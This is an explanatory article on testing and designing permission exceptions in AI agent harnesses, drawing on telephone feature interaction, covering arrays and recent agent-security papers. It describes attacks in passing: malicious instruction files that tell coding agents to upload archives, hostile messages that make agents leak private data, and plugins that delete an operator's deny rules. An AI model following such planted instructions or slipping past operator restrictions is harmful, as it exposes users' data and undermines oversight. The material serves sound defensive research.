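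Turning every exception on at once also doesn't show which ones to change, but a covering array can help narrow them down. Suppose only test 2 fails, and the cause is two exceptions that are both on. Fifteen pairs are on together in test 2, but twelve of them are also on together in a test that passed. The remaining possible causes are A with F, B with E, and C with D.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

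Testing every pair is enough only if failures need no more than two conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined records of software failures and counted the conditions needed to trigger each one. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when its power is on high and its timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Across all the software reviewed, the most complex failure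 in each system needed between four and six conditions.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes an "interaction rule" that most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but warns that no amount of coverage guarantees finding every defect.

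This is good evidence that testers can find many failures without trying every combination, but weaker evidence that complicated failures don't exist. The recall study left out 233 of 342 recalls because the records contained too little information. Error reports also include only the failures that somebody noticed, and a failure that needs eight conditions might go years without happening. Testing pairs also worked less well on some software, such as a NASA system for planning spacecraft operations, where it found more than 80% of certain planning flaws but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces.

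The number of tests needed rises with the number of values as well as the number of conditions. To cover every combination of *t* settings with *v* values each, a covering array needs at least vᵗ tests. Four-way coverage of on-off exceptions takes at least 16, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20 settings with ten values each might need 20,000. To reduce the number, testers usually group similar values, such as all addresses outside the company, and assume that all values in a group behave alike.

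The leak at Marta's company involves only two exceptions but needs four conditions: E1 is on, E2 is on, the new address is outside the company, and the edit comes before the message. A tester who covered every pair of exceptions but always used a company address would miss it. An ordinary covering array also doesn't include the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less effective for software in which failures depend on sequences of events.

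### Covering the order of actions

A sequence covering array is a set of tests that includes every order of any *t* events. For pairs of events, two tests are enough. One test has all the events in some order and the other has them in reverse, so every event comes before every other event in one of the tests.

Larger groups take more tests. Suppose an agent can edit an address, change a label, attach a file and send a message. Those four actions have 24 possible orders, but NIST gives a pattern of six tests that contains every order of any three. Applied to these actions, it becomes:

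| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit | Send | Label | Attach |
| 2 | Label | Edit | Attach | Send |
| 3 | Label | Send | Attach | Edit |
| 4 | Attach | Edit | Label | Send |
| 5 | Attach | Send | Label | Edit |
| 6 | Send | Edit | Attach | Label |

The three actions don't have to be next to each other. In test 1, for example, the edit comes before the new label and the attachment, with the message in between.

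A tester can run each of these six orders in each of the six configurations from the first table. Those 36 tests cover every order of three actions together with every combination of two exceptions. Trying every possible order in every possible configuration would take 24,576 tests.

In the simplest arrays, each event happens exactly once. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) also describes versions that let events repeat or be left out, and that let the tester exclude impossible orders. Tests of agents need to allow repeats and omissions because agents often repeat one action and never use another.

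The tester also has to connect the actions, so that a later one uses what an earlier one changed. If the agent edits Marta's address and then writes to somebody else, no leak occurs, but an array of action names would count that order as covered.

### Scripted models and real ones

A real agent chooses its own steps, so a tester can't simply tell it to follow a particular test case. Joshi tests harnesses with a scripted provider, a program that replaces the model and returns prepared replies. The harness receives the same tool calls in the same order every time, and three runs of the same test should produce identical records.

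Scripted tests don't show whether a real model would take those steps. This is often an advantage when testing a guard, because the guard should hold whatever the model does. But scripts cover only the routes a tester has thought of, and a real model may find others.

With a real model, the same configuration can be safe in one run and unsafe in the next. If the agent takes a dangerous path in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

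1 − 0.95ⁿ

A tester needs 59 runs to make that chance 95%, so testing all six configurations takes 354 runs for a single task. A rarer path, occurring in 1% of runs, would need 299 runs per configuration.

*TestifAI* (2026) describes a related use of covering arrays, in which testers of deep-learning systems combine several disturbances to a model's input. It criticises these methods for pursuing diversity and coverage without modelling how the combinations affect behaviour. Agent testing has a similar gap, because a tester can cover every pair of exceptions once and still have little idea how often each pair leads to harm.

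### Joshi's test matrix

The part of a harness that decides whether a call may run needs no model at all, so it is much easier to test thoroughly. Joshi proposes a matrix with four dimensions:

- the kind of rule that matches the call
- the permission mode
- the answer from a hook, an add-on program that can approve or refuse a call
- whether the automatic checker has flagged the call as dangerous.

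In every combination, the most restrictive decision must apply. If a hook approves a call that matches a deny rule, the harness must still refuse it. If the call matches an ask rule instead, it must still wait for a person to decide.

Suppose there are four kinds of rule (allow, ask, deny and none), six modes, three hook answers (approve, refuse and none) and two values for the flag. The matrix then has 4 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 144 cells. Covering every pair of values takes at least 24 tests, because the six modes and four kinds of rule alone form 24 pairs.

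Those 24 tests are also enough to cover every pair of values at least once. They combine each of the six modes, numbered 0 to 5, with each of the four kinds of rule, numbered 0 to 3. In each test, the remainder after dividing the sum of the two numbers by 3 selects the hook's answer, and the remainder after dividing the same sum by 2 selects the flag.

The 24 tests can miss a fault that depends on three values at once. Suppose a deny rule fails only in one particular mode, and only when a hook approves the call. The tests combine that mode with a deny rule only once, using one of the three hook answers, so they have a one-in-three chance of finding the fault. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 72 tests, half of the full matrix. With scripted replies, all 144 cells are easy to run, so there is little reason to leave any out.

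Covering arrays become useful when the matrix grows. Adding ten on-off exceptions would increase it to 147,456 cells, but the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings would still be 24.

### An audit by the harness's own author

Of the 30 checklist items Joshi applied to the harness behind the catalogue, 11 held, 14 did not, and five were untested. The item on precedence failed even though the project already had scripted tests of precedence matrices. Joshi publishes only the verdict for that item. Joshi writes that, in general, a table of cases misses any case that nobody listed and any decision the program makes outside the function under test.

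The totals are not a failure rate for harnesses in general. Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and did the scoring, without a second rater. Most scenarios ran once, with a scripted provider and nobody present to answer approval requests. Some observations counted against more than one item, so the 14 failures rest on 12 distinct observations. Still, Joshi had catalogued these problems in detail and found that nearly half of the checklist failed in Joshi's own program, which is a reason to doubt untested designs.

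Tests can also pass because they don't check anything that matters, a class of causes Joshi calls "blind test". In one case, the harness could run directly or through a connection to another program, but the default test run covered only the direct mode. Every check in that run passed, and nobody noticed that the tests for the other mode were failing.

Joshi's remedy is to plant small mistakes in a copy of the program and check whether any test fails. Swapping the order of two parallel results, for example, made 20 recorded cases fail. If no test fails, the tests are missing a scenario.

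### How much harness code do existing tests reach?

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to evaluate the tests that come with ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that interprets and handles tool calls. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and 41% of its branches, the alternative paths at each decision. They caught an average of 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted there.

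Individual agents varied widely around these averages. RD-Agent's tests caught 4% of the planted faults, while Kimi Code's caught 71%. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable stand-ins for models, tools and servers, which made it easier to set up realistic situations. Claude Code and Codex were not among the ten agents, so the study doesn't show how well their makers test them.

Xiong and colleagues also examined a random sample of 700 decisions in this code and found that tests had exercised every outcome for only 26% of them. Of the four kinds of decision they compared, those that applied a policy had the highest rate, at 15 out of 30. The rate was 18% for decisions about recovering from errors and 14% for those about coordinating an agent's steps. Policy decisions may be easier to test because a tester can set the policy's answer directly.

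Even complete branch coverage wouldn't show that exceptions are safe together. With ten exceptions, a tester could run the harness once with all of them off and once with each one on alone. Those eleven tests could exercise both outcomes of every exception, but they would never turn on two at once, so they would miss unsafe combinations, just as justifying each exception separately does.

Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to improve coverage. It uses a language model to write tests and helps the model find out what each part of the harness requires from the others. For example, a test needs a tool call with the right fields to reach the code that handles the call.

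They tried it on 250 past bugs, specifying which function or class contained each one. Its tests exposed 43, while the best existing tools exposed two. On recent versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those. One bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, which removed secret values from its saved history but missed those inside nested lists. Its developers have since fixed this.

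Model usage for that search cost about $82, although people still had to inspect every failure. HarnessTester is useful for finding bugs, but it missed 207 of the 250 past bugs even when it was told where to look. Most of its targets were ordinary coding errors, so the results don't show how well it would find two exceptions that are each correct but fail together.

### Removing one permission at a time

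Testers can also vary the permissions themselves. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this for the instruction files that projects supply to coding agents. These files usually explain how to build and test the software, but a malicious one might tell the agent to upload data somewhere. Aletheia tests whether the agent needs the permissions that a file asks for:

1. A language model turns the file's requests into a list of permissions.
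2. The agent does a task in a sandbox with all of them.
3. The agent does the same task again from the same starting point, with one permission removed.
4. The same functional tests check the results of both runs.
5. If both results pass, Aletheia marks the removed permission as unnecessary and flags the file as suspicious.

It repeats steps 3 to 5 for every permission, so a file with *n* permissions needs *n* + 1 runs. In the paper's example, a developer wants to rename a function, and the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive first. Without access to the upload destination, the agent still renames the function correctly, so the task doesn't need that access.

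Removing an entry from the list doesn't always remove access. If one permission allows reading a file and another allows reading the whole folder, the agent can still read the file after the first is removed. Aletheia therefore compares what the sandbox allows before and after the removal, and draws no conclusion if nothing has changed. Tests of exceptions need the same precaution, because turning off an exception has no effect if a broader one covers the same action.

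Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of $0.22. The researchers used one model and one task, renaming a function, which needs very few permissions. Other tasks need permissions that this one doesn't, such as permission to publish a release, so the error rate could be quite different in everyday work.

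Shi and colleagues also explain why the separate results can't simply be combined. Suppose a file requests two editing tools, either of which can rename the function. If one is removed, the agent can use the other, so Aletheia correctly marks each one as unnecessary. But if the developer removes both, the agent can't do the job.

This is the problem of justified exceptions in reverse. Each removal is harmless while the other tool remains, just as each exception is harmless while the other guard remains. Testing every pair of removals as well would raise the number of runs for ten permissions from 11 to 56. A covering array would include every pair in six runs, but a failure would be harder to trace to its cause.

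### Measuring the risk of a combination

A yes-or-no test is too crude when attacks on an agent succeed only some of the time. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 paper, introduces CCL-Bench, which measures how much of the risk comes from the combination. It takes tasks from existing security benchmarks and makes matched versions that differ in what the agent has, mainly untrusted input, private data and a tool that can send data out. Each can be useful and safe without the others, but together they let a hostile message make the agent leak data.

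Three ingredients that can be present or absent give eight versions. Let *r* be the share of attacks that succeed, and write U, P and O for untrusted input, private data and an outward tool. A standard measure of the three-way interaction is:

r(UPO) − r(UP) − r(UO) − r(PO) + r(U) + r(P) + r(O) − r(none)

If attacks succeed 20% of the time when private data, untrusted input and an outward tool are all present, and never otherwise, the three-way interaction is 20 percentage points. If they succeed 20% of the time with untrusted input and an outward tool, whether or not private data is present, the three-way interaction is zero. The complete system has the same 20% risk in both cases, so a test of the complete system alone can't distinguish them.

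In the paper's main results, 27.03% of attacks on undefended agents succeeded, and a shield designed to break up dangerous combinations reduced this to 1.18%. Determining how much of the 27.03% depends on ingredients being present together requires the matched versions.

Part of any such interaction is true by definition, because an agent can leak private data only if it has some and has a way to send it. The measurement is more informative about harms that don't strictly require every ingredient, such as an unauthorised change to a file. It covers what an agent has access to, so measuring exceptions would require matched versions with each exception on and off.

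### How does a test know that an outcome is bad?

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the outcome is acceptable. NIST's *Our Research Program* describes it as the expected output for each test. The oracle for Joshi's matrix is simple, because a short rule gives the right decision for every cell. An oracle for the leak to Marta is harder to define, because a test that compared each decision with the written rules would pass.

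Apel and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to discuss feature interactions without a specification of what the combined features should do. Testers take some general requirements for granted, such as that a program must not crash, but leaks rarely cause crashes. In the e-mail example that Apel and colleagues retell, the requirement is that any message that arrives encrypted must leave encrypted. A tester can check this by watching the outgoing mail, without knowing which features are on.

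The same approach works for Marta's company. The test sends all mail to a dummy server, which records the actual addresses. It then checks for any message to an outside address that didn't result from a person's approval. Somebody still has to think of this requirement, which is R from the contact-list example.

Whether a test finds harm depends on what evidence it checks. *SafeClawBench* (2026) separates three kinds: whether the model's text goes along with a harmful request, whether the records show harmful actions, and whether harm happens in a sandbox. An agent could agree to something harmful and then fail to do it, or refuse after it has already acted. SafeClawBench's scores compare models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often incidents happen in real use. Its sandbox also does not cover some harms, such as those that develop over a long period or involve outside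 services.

Even the harness's report can be wrong. In Joshi's audit, someone pressed Stop four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness reported that the command had been aborted, but the command kept running and finished in all three trials, so a test that read only the report would have passed.

To detect leaked secrets, testers can plant a recognisable fake password and search for it in everything the agent sends out. This check is easy to run and raises few false alarms, but it misses private information that the agent has summarised in its own words.

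Testers can sometimes compare runs with each other instead of checking them against a written requirement. Joshi recommends recording the harness's decisions in thousands of cases and rerunning the cases after every change, so that a person can approve or reject each difference. This works like the change-impact analysis that Fisler and colleagues built for access policies. But a decision that was already wrong when it was recorded will keep passing.

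A tester could compare exceptions in a similar way by running the same scripted steps with no exceptions, with each exception alone and with each pair. Ten exceptions would take 56 configurations. The test would report any outcome that occurs with a pair but with neither exception alone. When nobody is there to approve actions, the message sent after the edit reaches Marta's personal address only if E1 and E2 are both on, so the test would report it even if nobody had written down R. It would also report many combinations that users wanted, and a person would have to review them all. Nobody seems to have tried this on a deployed agent, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

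### Testing compared with formal verification

Formal verification handles combinations much more efficiently. In the formal model of the contact list, E1 and E2 are true-or-false values. An engineer can leave them unset, along with eight others, and a solver will search all 1,024 configurations at once. The engineer doesn't need a covering array or the assumption that failures involve few conditions.

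Testing is better than a formal model at finding faults in the program itself. Someone writing a formal model would probably assume that Stop ends a command and that the harness removes secrets from saved histories. Tests showed that neither was true in the harnesses concerned.

| | Testing the real harness | Searching a formal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten on-off exceptions** | Six configurations cover all pairs | One search covers all 1,024 |
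| **Order of actions** | Only the orders in the tests | Every order, sometimes up to a length limit |
| **Coding errors in the harness** | Found if a test reaches them | Missed unless the model includes them |
| **A requirement nobody wrote down** | Usually missed, though comparing runs may help | Missed |
| **Machine time** | About four minutes for Joshi's recorded cases | Often under a second for a single policy |
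| **Main human effort** | Setting up realistic situations and judging outcomes | Describing the tools and guards correctly |

The times in the table come from different systems and tasks, so they show only the rough scale. For both methods, people's time is likely to be the larger cost.

A team can also use the methods together. If a formal search finds that an edit followed by a message leaks data, a developer can write a scripted test that makes those two tool calls on the real harness. The leak is confirmed if the message goes out, but if the harness blocks it, the formal model is missing a guard. After fixing the leak, the developer can keep the test to catch any later exception that reopens the path, as long as the test runs with that exception turned on.

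## How can exceptions be granted without opening a path?

Developers use verification and testing to look for unsafe combinations that already exist. They can also design the harness so that fewer combinations are unsafe. Some telephone engineers tried this by fixing in advance how features could affect one another, while others supervised the features during calls.

### Fixing how features combine

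Pamela Zave and the software engineering researcher Michael Jackson conceived Distributed Feature Composition in 1996. Each feature is a separate module, and a router adds the modules to a call one at a time to form a chain. The router follows the same procedure whatever the features do, and a feature can affect a call only from its own place in the chain.

In the call-blocking example, Carol blocked calls from Alice, but Bob's forwarding put Bob's address on Alice's call, so it got through. Under the rules that Zave sets out in *From Architecture to Requirements*, the same call would end differently:

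1. Alice's phone starts a call with her address as the source and Bob's as the target.
2. The router passes the call through any features Alice has for outgoing calls.
3. The router then finds Bob's forwarding, which changes the target to Carol.
4. Because the target has changed, the router looks up Carol's features for incoming calls and finds Call Blocking.
5. Call Blocking finds Alice's address on the call and stops it.

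Step 5 works because features on the receiving side must not change the source address. Features on the calling side may change it, but only to a more abstract address, such as from a telephone's address to one for the role of the person using it. The doctor who calls patients from home can therefore still show the practice's address.

Step 4 fixes the Do Not Disturb example, in which a forwarded call never reached Carol's feature. No module has to know which others are present. As Zave writes in *Ideal Address Translation*, adding a feature doesn't require changing the old ones.

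The rules don't fix every example. They hide Bob's forwarding address from the caller's side to protect his privacy, so a feature that screens outgoing calls can't check where Bob forwards them. Somebody had to choose between Bob's privacy and the caller's screening, and the architecture applies that choice to everyone.

The guarantees also hold only where every feature follows the rules, which old features and other companies' networks may not do. Zave made most of the progress after giving up on accommodating every existing system. Splitting a service into modules made it slower, although Zave says it performed comparably to other internet telephone services.

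Engineers also have to put each subscriber's own features in order. If Voice Mail answers before Return Call has recorded the caller's number, the subscriber can't call back. Both features work in the opposite order. Zimmer and Atlee (2012) point out in *Ordering Features by Category* that *n* features have *n*! possible orders. They sorted 352 telephone features into 14 categories, such as blocking, redirecting and billing. A program ranks the possible category orders, and an expert then orders the features within each category. With twelve features in three categories of four, this leaves 3! + 3 × 4! = 78 orders to consider instead of 479 million.

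Some telephone features, such as Cancel Call Waiting, exist only to switch off another feature. Zimmer and Atlee treat such a feature as part of the one it switches off and give it no separate place in their ordering of features. Most exceptions to an agent's guards likewise exist only to switch off a particular guard. A designer could write each exception into the guard it relaxes, as Cedar's "unless" clauses allow, so that it can't switch off any other guard.

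Distributed Feature Composition worked in real products. According to AT&T's *Distributed Feature Composition*, the team built eleven advanced features in two months for the trial of an internet telephone service that later had 100,000 customers. This account comes from the architecture's makers, and it gives no count of the bad interactions that the rules prevented.

### Supervising features during a call

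A feature manager is a program that watches calls and controls which features may respond to an event. Calder and colleagues describe several ways to give it the information it needs. Engineers can write tables of which features may be active together, but each new feature needs an entry for every existing one. They can also run each feature alone in a closed test network and record its behaviour for the manager to use later. This works even for old systems with no documentation.

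Marples and Magill built a manager that needs no advance information. When more than one feature tries to handle the same event, the manager treats this as an interaction. It then tries the possible responses, undoes them, and chooses one by a simple order of precedence.

Other researchers let the features negotiate by exchanging proposals until they found an outcome that all could accept. The equipment maker Mitel used a version of this in a commercial product. But features had few ways to communicate on existing networks, so negotiation often required changing the network.

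All of these methods add processing to live calls. The methods with the most advance information found the best resolutions, but relying on that information made them worse at handling new features, and handling new features was the main reason to work at run time.

A manager like Marples and Magill's would not detect the leak at Marta's company, because the address change and the message are separate events and only one exception applies to each. Trying a response and then undoing it wouldn't help much, because the harness can't take back a sent e-mail. A manager for agents would need to keep track of earlier steps and act before anything leaves the system.

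### Five rules for exceptions

The telephone remedies and the six mechanisms suggest five rules for designing exceptions. Joshi includes versions of most of them in the catalogue and checked some in the audit of Joshi's own harness.

| Rule | Mechanism it blocks | Result in Joshi's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide refusals first | A check that comes too late in the order | Did not hold |
| Check the resolved target | A name that comes to refer to something else | Not tested |
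| Store grants where the agent can't write | Data that the agent can change | Held |
| Bind a grant to its mode, scope and expiry | A rule that outlives its setting; authority passed through another component | Held for unwatched turns, the only part checked |
| Review exceptions again when a tool is added | A weaker check for large or slow cases | No direct equivalent |

If the harness decides refusals first, every check that might refuse a call runs before an exception can end the process. An exception could still skip checks that only require a person's approval, so it should also name the one check it skips. For example, the scan for customers' personal data would then still run on messages that use the approved template. The drawback is that calls wait for checks that a broader exception would have skipped.

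Checking the resolved target means finding what a name currently refers to and passing exactly that to the tool, as in the contact list repair. For files, Joshi adds that a sandbox should protect forbidden paths that don't exist yet. In Joshi's harness, the sandbox added tens of milliseconds to each command.

Joshi tests whether grants are stored safely by having the agent's file tools and a sandboxed shell try to write to the grant file in every mode. Every attempt must fail. The data a grant relies on needs protection too. An administrator can keep E1 in a locked settings file, but E1 still depends on labels and addresses that the agent can edit.

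If a grant is limited to a mode, a task, a user and an end date, the ordinary guard applies outside those limits. Claude Code does part of this when it suspends broad rules in auto mode. Naming the user limits borrowed authority, provided every agent and service along the way receives the limit and enforces it. The drawback is that work stops when a grant expires. Joshi describes an overnight job that hits a limit, resumes in a stricter mode, and then refuses commands that no rule allows.

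A new tool can break an assumption behind an old exception. In the earlier example of attachments, the size limit on the scan was reasonable until the agent could pack many files into one archive. Reviewing every exception for every new tool would take too long, but a short record could show which ones need it. For E1, the record might be:

- **Skips:** approval for messages to contacts labelled "internal".
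- **Depends on:** those contacts having company addresses that only a person can change.
- **Review when:** a tool or another exception lets the agent change contacts.

An administrator about to add E2 could search the records for "contacts" and find E1. OpenAI's written justifications for its own rules have no entry that would allow such a search. An author may also overlook a dependency. A program that lists the data each exception reads would help, because nobody would need to foresee how the data might change.

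### Emergency access in hospitals

Some exceptions can't wait for approval. Hospitals handle these with "break-glass" access. A doctor normally can't open the records of patients in someone else's care, but in an emergency the doctor can override this by giving a reason. The system logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards.

An agent's harness could offer something similar. Suppose a company's settings stop its agent from restarting live servers. At three in the morning, the engineer on call needs a restart and can't reach anyone who could change the rule. The engineer gives a reason, the harness lifts that one restriction for thirty minutes, and a colleague reads the log the next day.

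A person has to make the request. Expecting a review can deter an engineer who would have to answer for misuse, but there is little reason to expect it to deter an agent. The log must also be somewhere the agent can't write to.

A later review can confirm that a restart was necessary, but it can't restore a deleted database. Break-glass access therefore suits reversible actions, and emergencies in which waiting would do more harm than a mistake. If people use it every day, the reviewer will face the same fatigue as someone approving requests, and the ordinary rule is probably too strict. Nobody seems to have measured how well break-glass access works for agents.

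### Four responses to a tool call

Doshi and colleagues propose sorting an agent's possible actions into four tiers. In their example, a calendar agent moves meetings and e-mails the people attending:

| Tier | What the harness does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an e-mail |
| Require | Makes sure that the action happens | Everyone attending must get one e-mail after a change |
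| Allow | Lets the action run without asking | The first such e-mail needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The user decides whether an e-mail may include private information |

Most agent tools have equivalents of block, allow and confirm, but usually no way to require an action. Requirements matter here because an agent can move a meeting without telling anyone and not violate any prohibition, but people will still turn up at the wrong time.

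The allow entry is a good model for an exception. It waives only the requirement that the e-mail be necessary, so the rule on private data still applies to the e-mail's contents. Doshi et al. suggest that e-mails to colleagues could skip confirmation, which is riskier because E1 at Marta's company was the same kind of exception. Such an exception is safe only if the harness checks where each message will go at the time the agent sends it.

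The harness chooses a tier using labels on data and tools. It would block data labelled "private" from going to a tool that can write outside the company. If data were labelled as possibly containing personal information, the harness would ask the user.

Doshi and colleagues have checked this design only in the small Alloy model of the calendar agent. They plan to build the program that would enforce it on real tool calls.

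### Breaking up dangerous combinations

CAPSPLIT-IB, the shield proposed in *Unsafe Only in Combination*, works from a list of dangerous combinations of capabilities. It represents each one as a weighted hyperedge, a link that can join any number of items. One hyperedge might join an untrusted message, a private database and a tool that sends data out. When a tool call would complete a dangerous combination, the shield looks for the smallest change that makes the call safe.

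A simple version of the problem is:

minimise the total cost of the changes, so that every dangerous combination loses at least one member

Suppose an agent is answering a customer's e-mail. Hiding the e-mail has a penalty of 10 because the agent couldn't do the job, asking the user before sending the reply has a penalty of 3, and withholding the database has a penalty of 1. The shield withholds the database because that has the lowest penalty. If the customer has asked about an order, the agent needs the database, so the penalty for withholding it might be 8, and the shield would ask the user instead. A permanent rule would have to make the same choice for both e-mails.

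Removing one member of a minimal unsafe set is enough to make the set safe, according to Spera's result. But someone has to list the dangerous combinations first, as in Spera's model.

CAPSPLIT-IB is one of the few proposals that have been tested on working agents. The drop in successful attacks to 1.18% is for three sets of security tasks combined, including one the researchers had held back for testing. On tasks that depend on context, agents did better with CAPSPLIT-IB than with defences that track data flow. These results all concern hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Nothing hostile happened at Marta's company, so the results don't show how well the shield would handle two well-meant exceptions.

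### Which changes to the rules can a harness accept?

Some harnesses let another program, such as a plugin or a team's approval service, answer approval requests for the user. The answer may include a change to the rules, such as "always allow this command". In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) work out which changes a harness can safely accept from a program it trusts only to answer requests.

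They call the person who runs the agent the operator. Let R be the current rules and M(R) the set of actions that at least one check refuses under them. An update *u* turns R into u(R). If the harness keeps no record of who wrote each rule, it is safe exactly when every update it accepts satisfies:

M(R) ⊆ M(u(R))

After an update, the harness must still refuse everything it refused before. If every accepted update meets this condition, the operator's original refusals remain in force after any number of updates. The condition is also necessary because, without a record of authors, the harness can't distinguish the current rules from the ones the operator started with, so any refusal that an update removes might be the operator's.

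M(R) covers every check that reads the rules. Under deny overrides, adding an allow rule can't weaken a deny rule in the permission check. But a sandbox may use the same allow rules as its list of internet hosts that commands can reach. Adding an allow rule for a host then removes one of the sandbox's refusals, so the harness has to reject the new rule.

A harness that records who wrote each rule can accept more changes, because it can let each program delete or replace only its own rules. This protects everyone else's prohibitions as long as a prohibition from any author still applies. The harness only has to compare author labels. But labels can't help with a sandbox's list of permitted hosts, because a host added by one author is open to everyone.

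Comparing labels also avoids a problem that occurs with redundant firewall rules. The first condition lets a plugin delete the operator's rule against `aws s3 rm` because a deny rule for every `aws` command still covers it. If the operator later removes the broad rule, nothing stops the agent from deleting stored files. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the operator doesn't change the rules during the run. A harness that compared labels would reject the plugin's deletion because the operator wrote the narrower rule.

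When someone answers "always" to a request for `git status`, a harness may save a rule that allows every command starting with `git`. Fei and colleagues also prove that saving such answers is safe only if the saved rule either never outranks a deny rule or covers only the exact call in the request. Under deny overrides, the first condition always holds. Where the last matching rule wins, a saved answer comes after the operator's rules and can outrank them, so the harness must save only the exact call.

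Fei and colleagues built a repair for Claude Code, which does not record who wrote each rule, by adding one check at the step that every update passes through. The check rejects any attempt by an answering program to delete or replace a deny rule. It also limits allow rules that the sandbox reads to the current session, while other "always allow" answers still work. If the check rejects an update, the harness rejects the whole answer.

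The repair preserved the operator's restrictions in all of the researchers' tests on Claude Code and in 20,000 random runs on a model of its settings. It should also inconvenience few people, because only two of the 2,227 marketplace plugins they examined send rule updates. Until a harness has such a check, the researchers advise operators to keep deny rules in administrator-managed settings, which rule updates can't change.

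The repair limits what other programs can do to the rules, but the operator can still add two exceptions that are unsafe together. At Marta's company, both exceptions came from administrators who were authorized to add them.

### Will people leave the guards on?

The main objection to strict guards is that people switch them off. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox with no network access, as something users "are sure to disable quickly", but they give no figures. Anthropic's data lends some support, since many users had written allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command.

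Adam and colleagues propose replacing the blanket restriction with a separate policy for each tool call. In one example, a developer asks an agent to copy a settings file into a project and later to publish the project. If the file contains a secret key, the policy for the publishing step hides the file or blocks the network. If the file is harmless, the agent can publish everything.

A program first analyses each tool's code to find out whether the tool can write files or use the network. The tool's developer then puts a small sandbox around each of those operations, and the sandbox receives the policy for the current call. The analysis also checks that the developer hasn't missed any operations.

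They compared four setups on three scenarios, each with a legitimate version and a harmful one:

| Setup | Harmful versions blocked | Legitimate versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a change the user had requested to a settings file, but allowed two leaks over the network. The test was very small, and the researchers replayed recorded sessions and supplied the right policy for each call. It shows that the sandboxes can enforce a good policy, but not that a deployed system would choose one. Tool developers would also have to change their code.

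Doshi and colleagues offer another reply to the objection, which is to require confirmation only for decisions that could lead to an actual loss. At Marta's company, the agent would need approval to send messages to outside addresses but not to company addresses. If it sent 200 messages a week and ten went outside, the user would get ten requests instead of 200 and would have less reason to turn the guard off.

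Those ten requests would still depend on the user's attention, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer requests may help, but Doshi and colleagues haven't measured how many their scheme would produce or how carefully people would answer them. Blocking an action is safer than asking the user when the loss would be irreversible.
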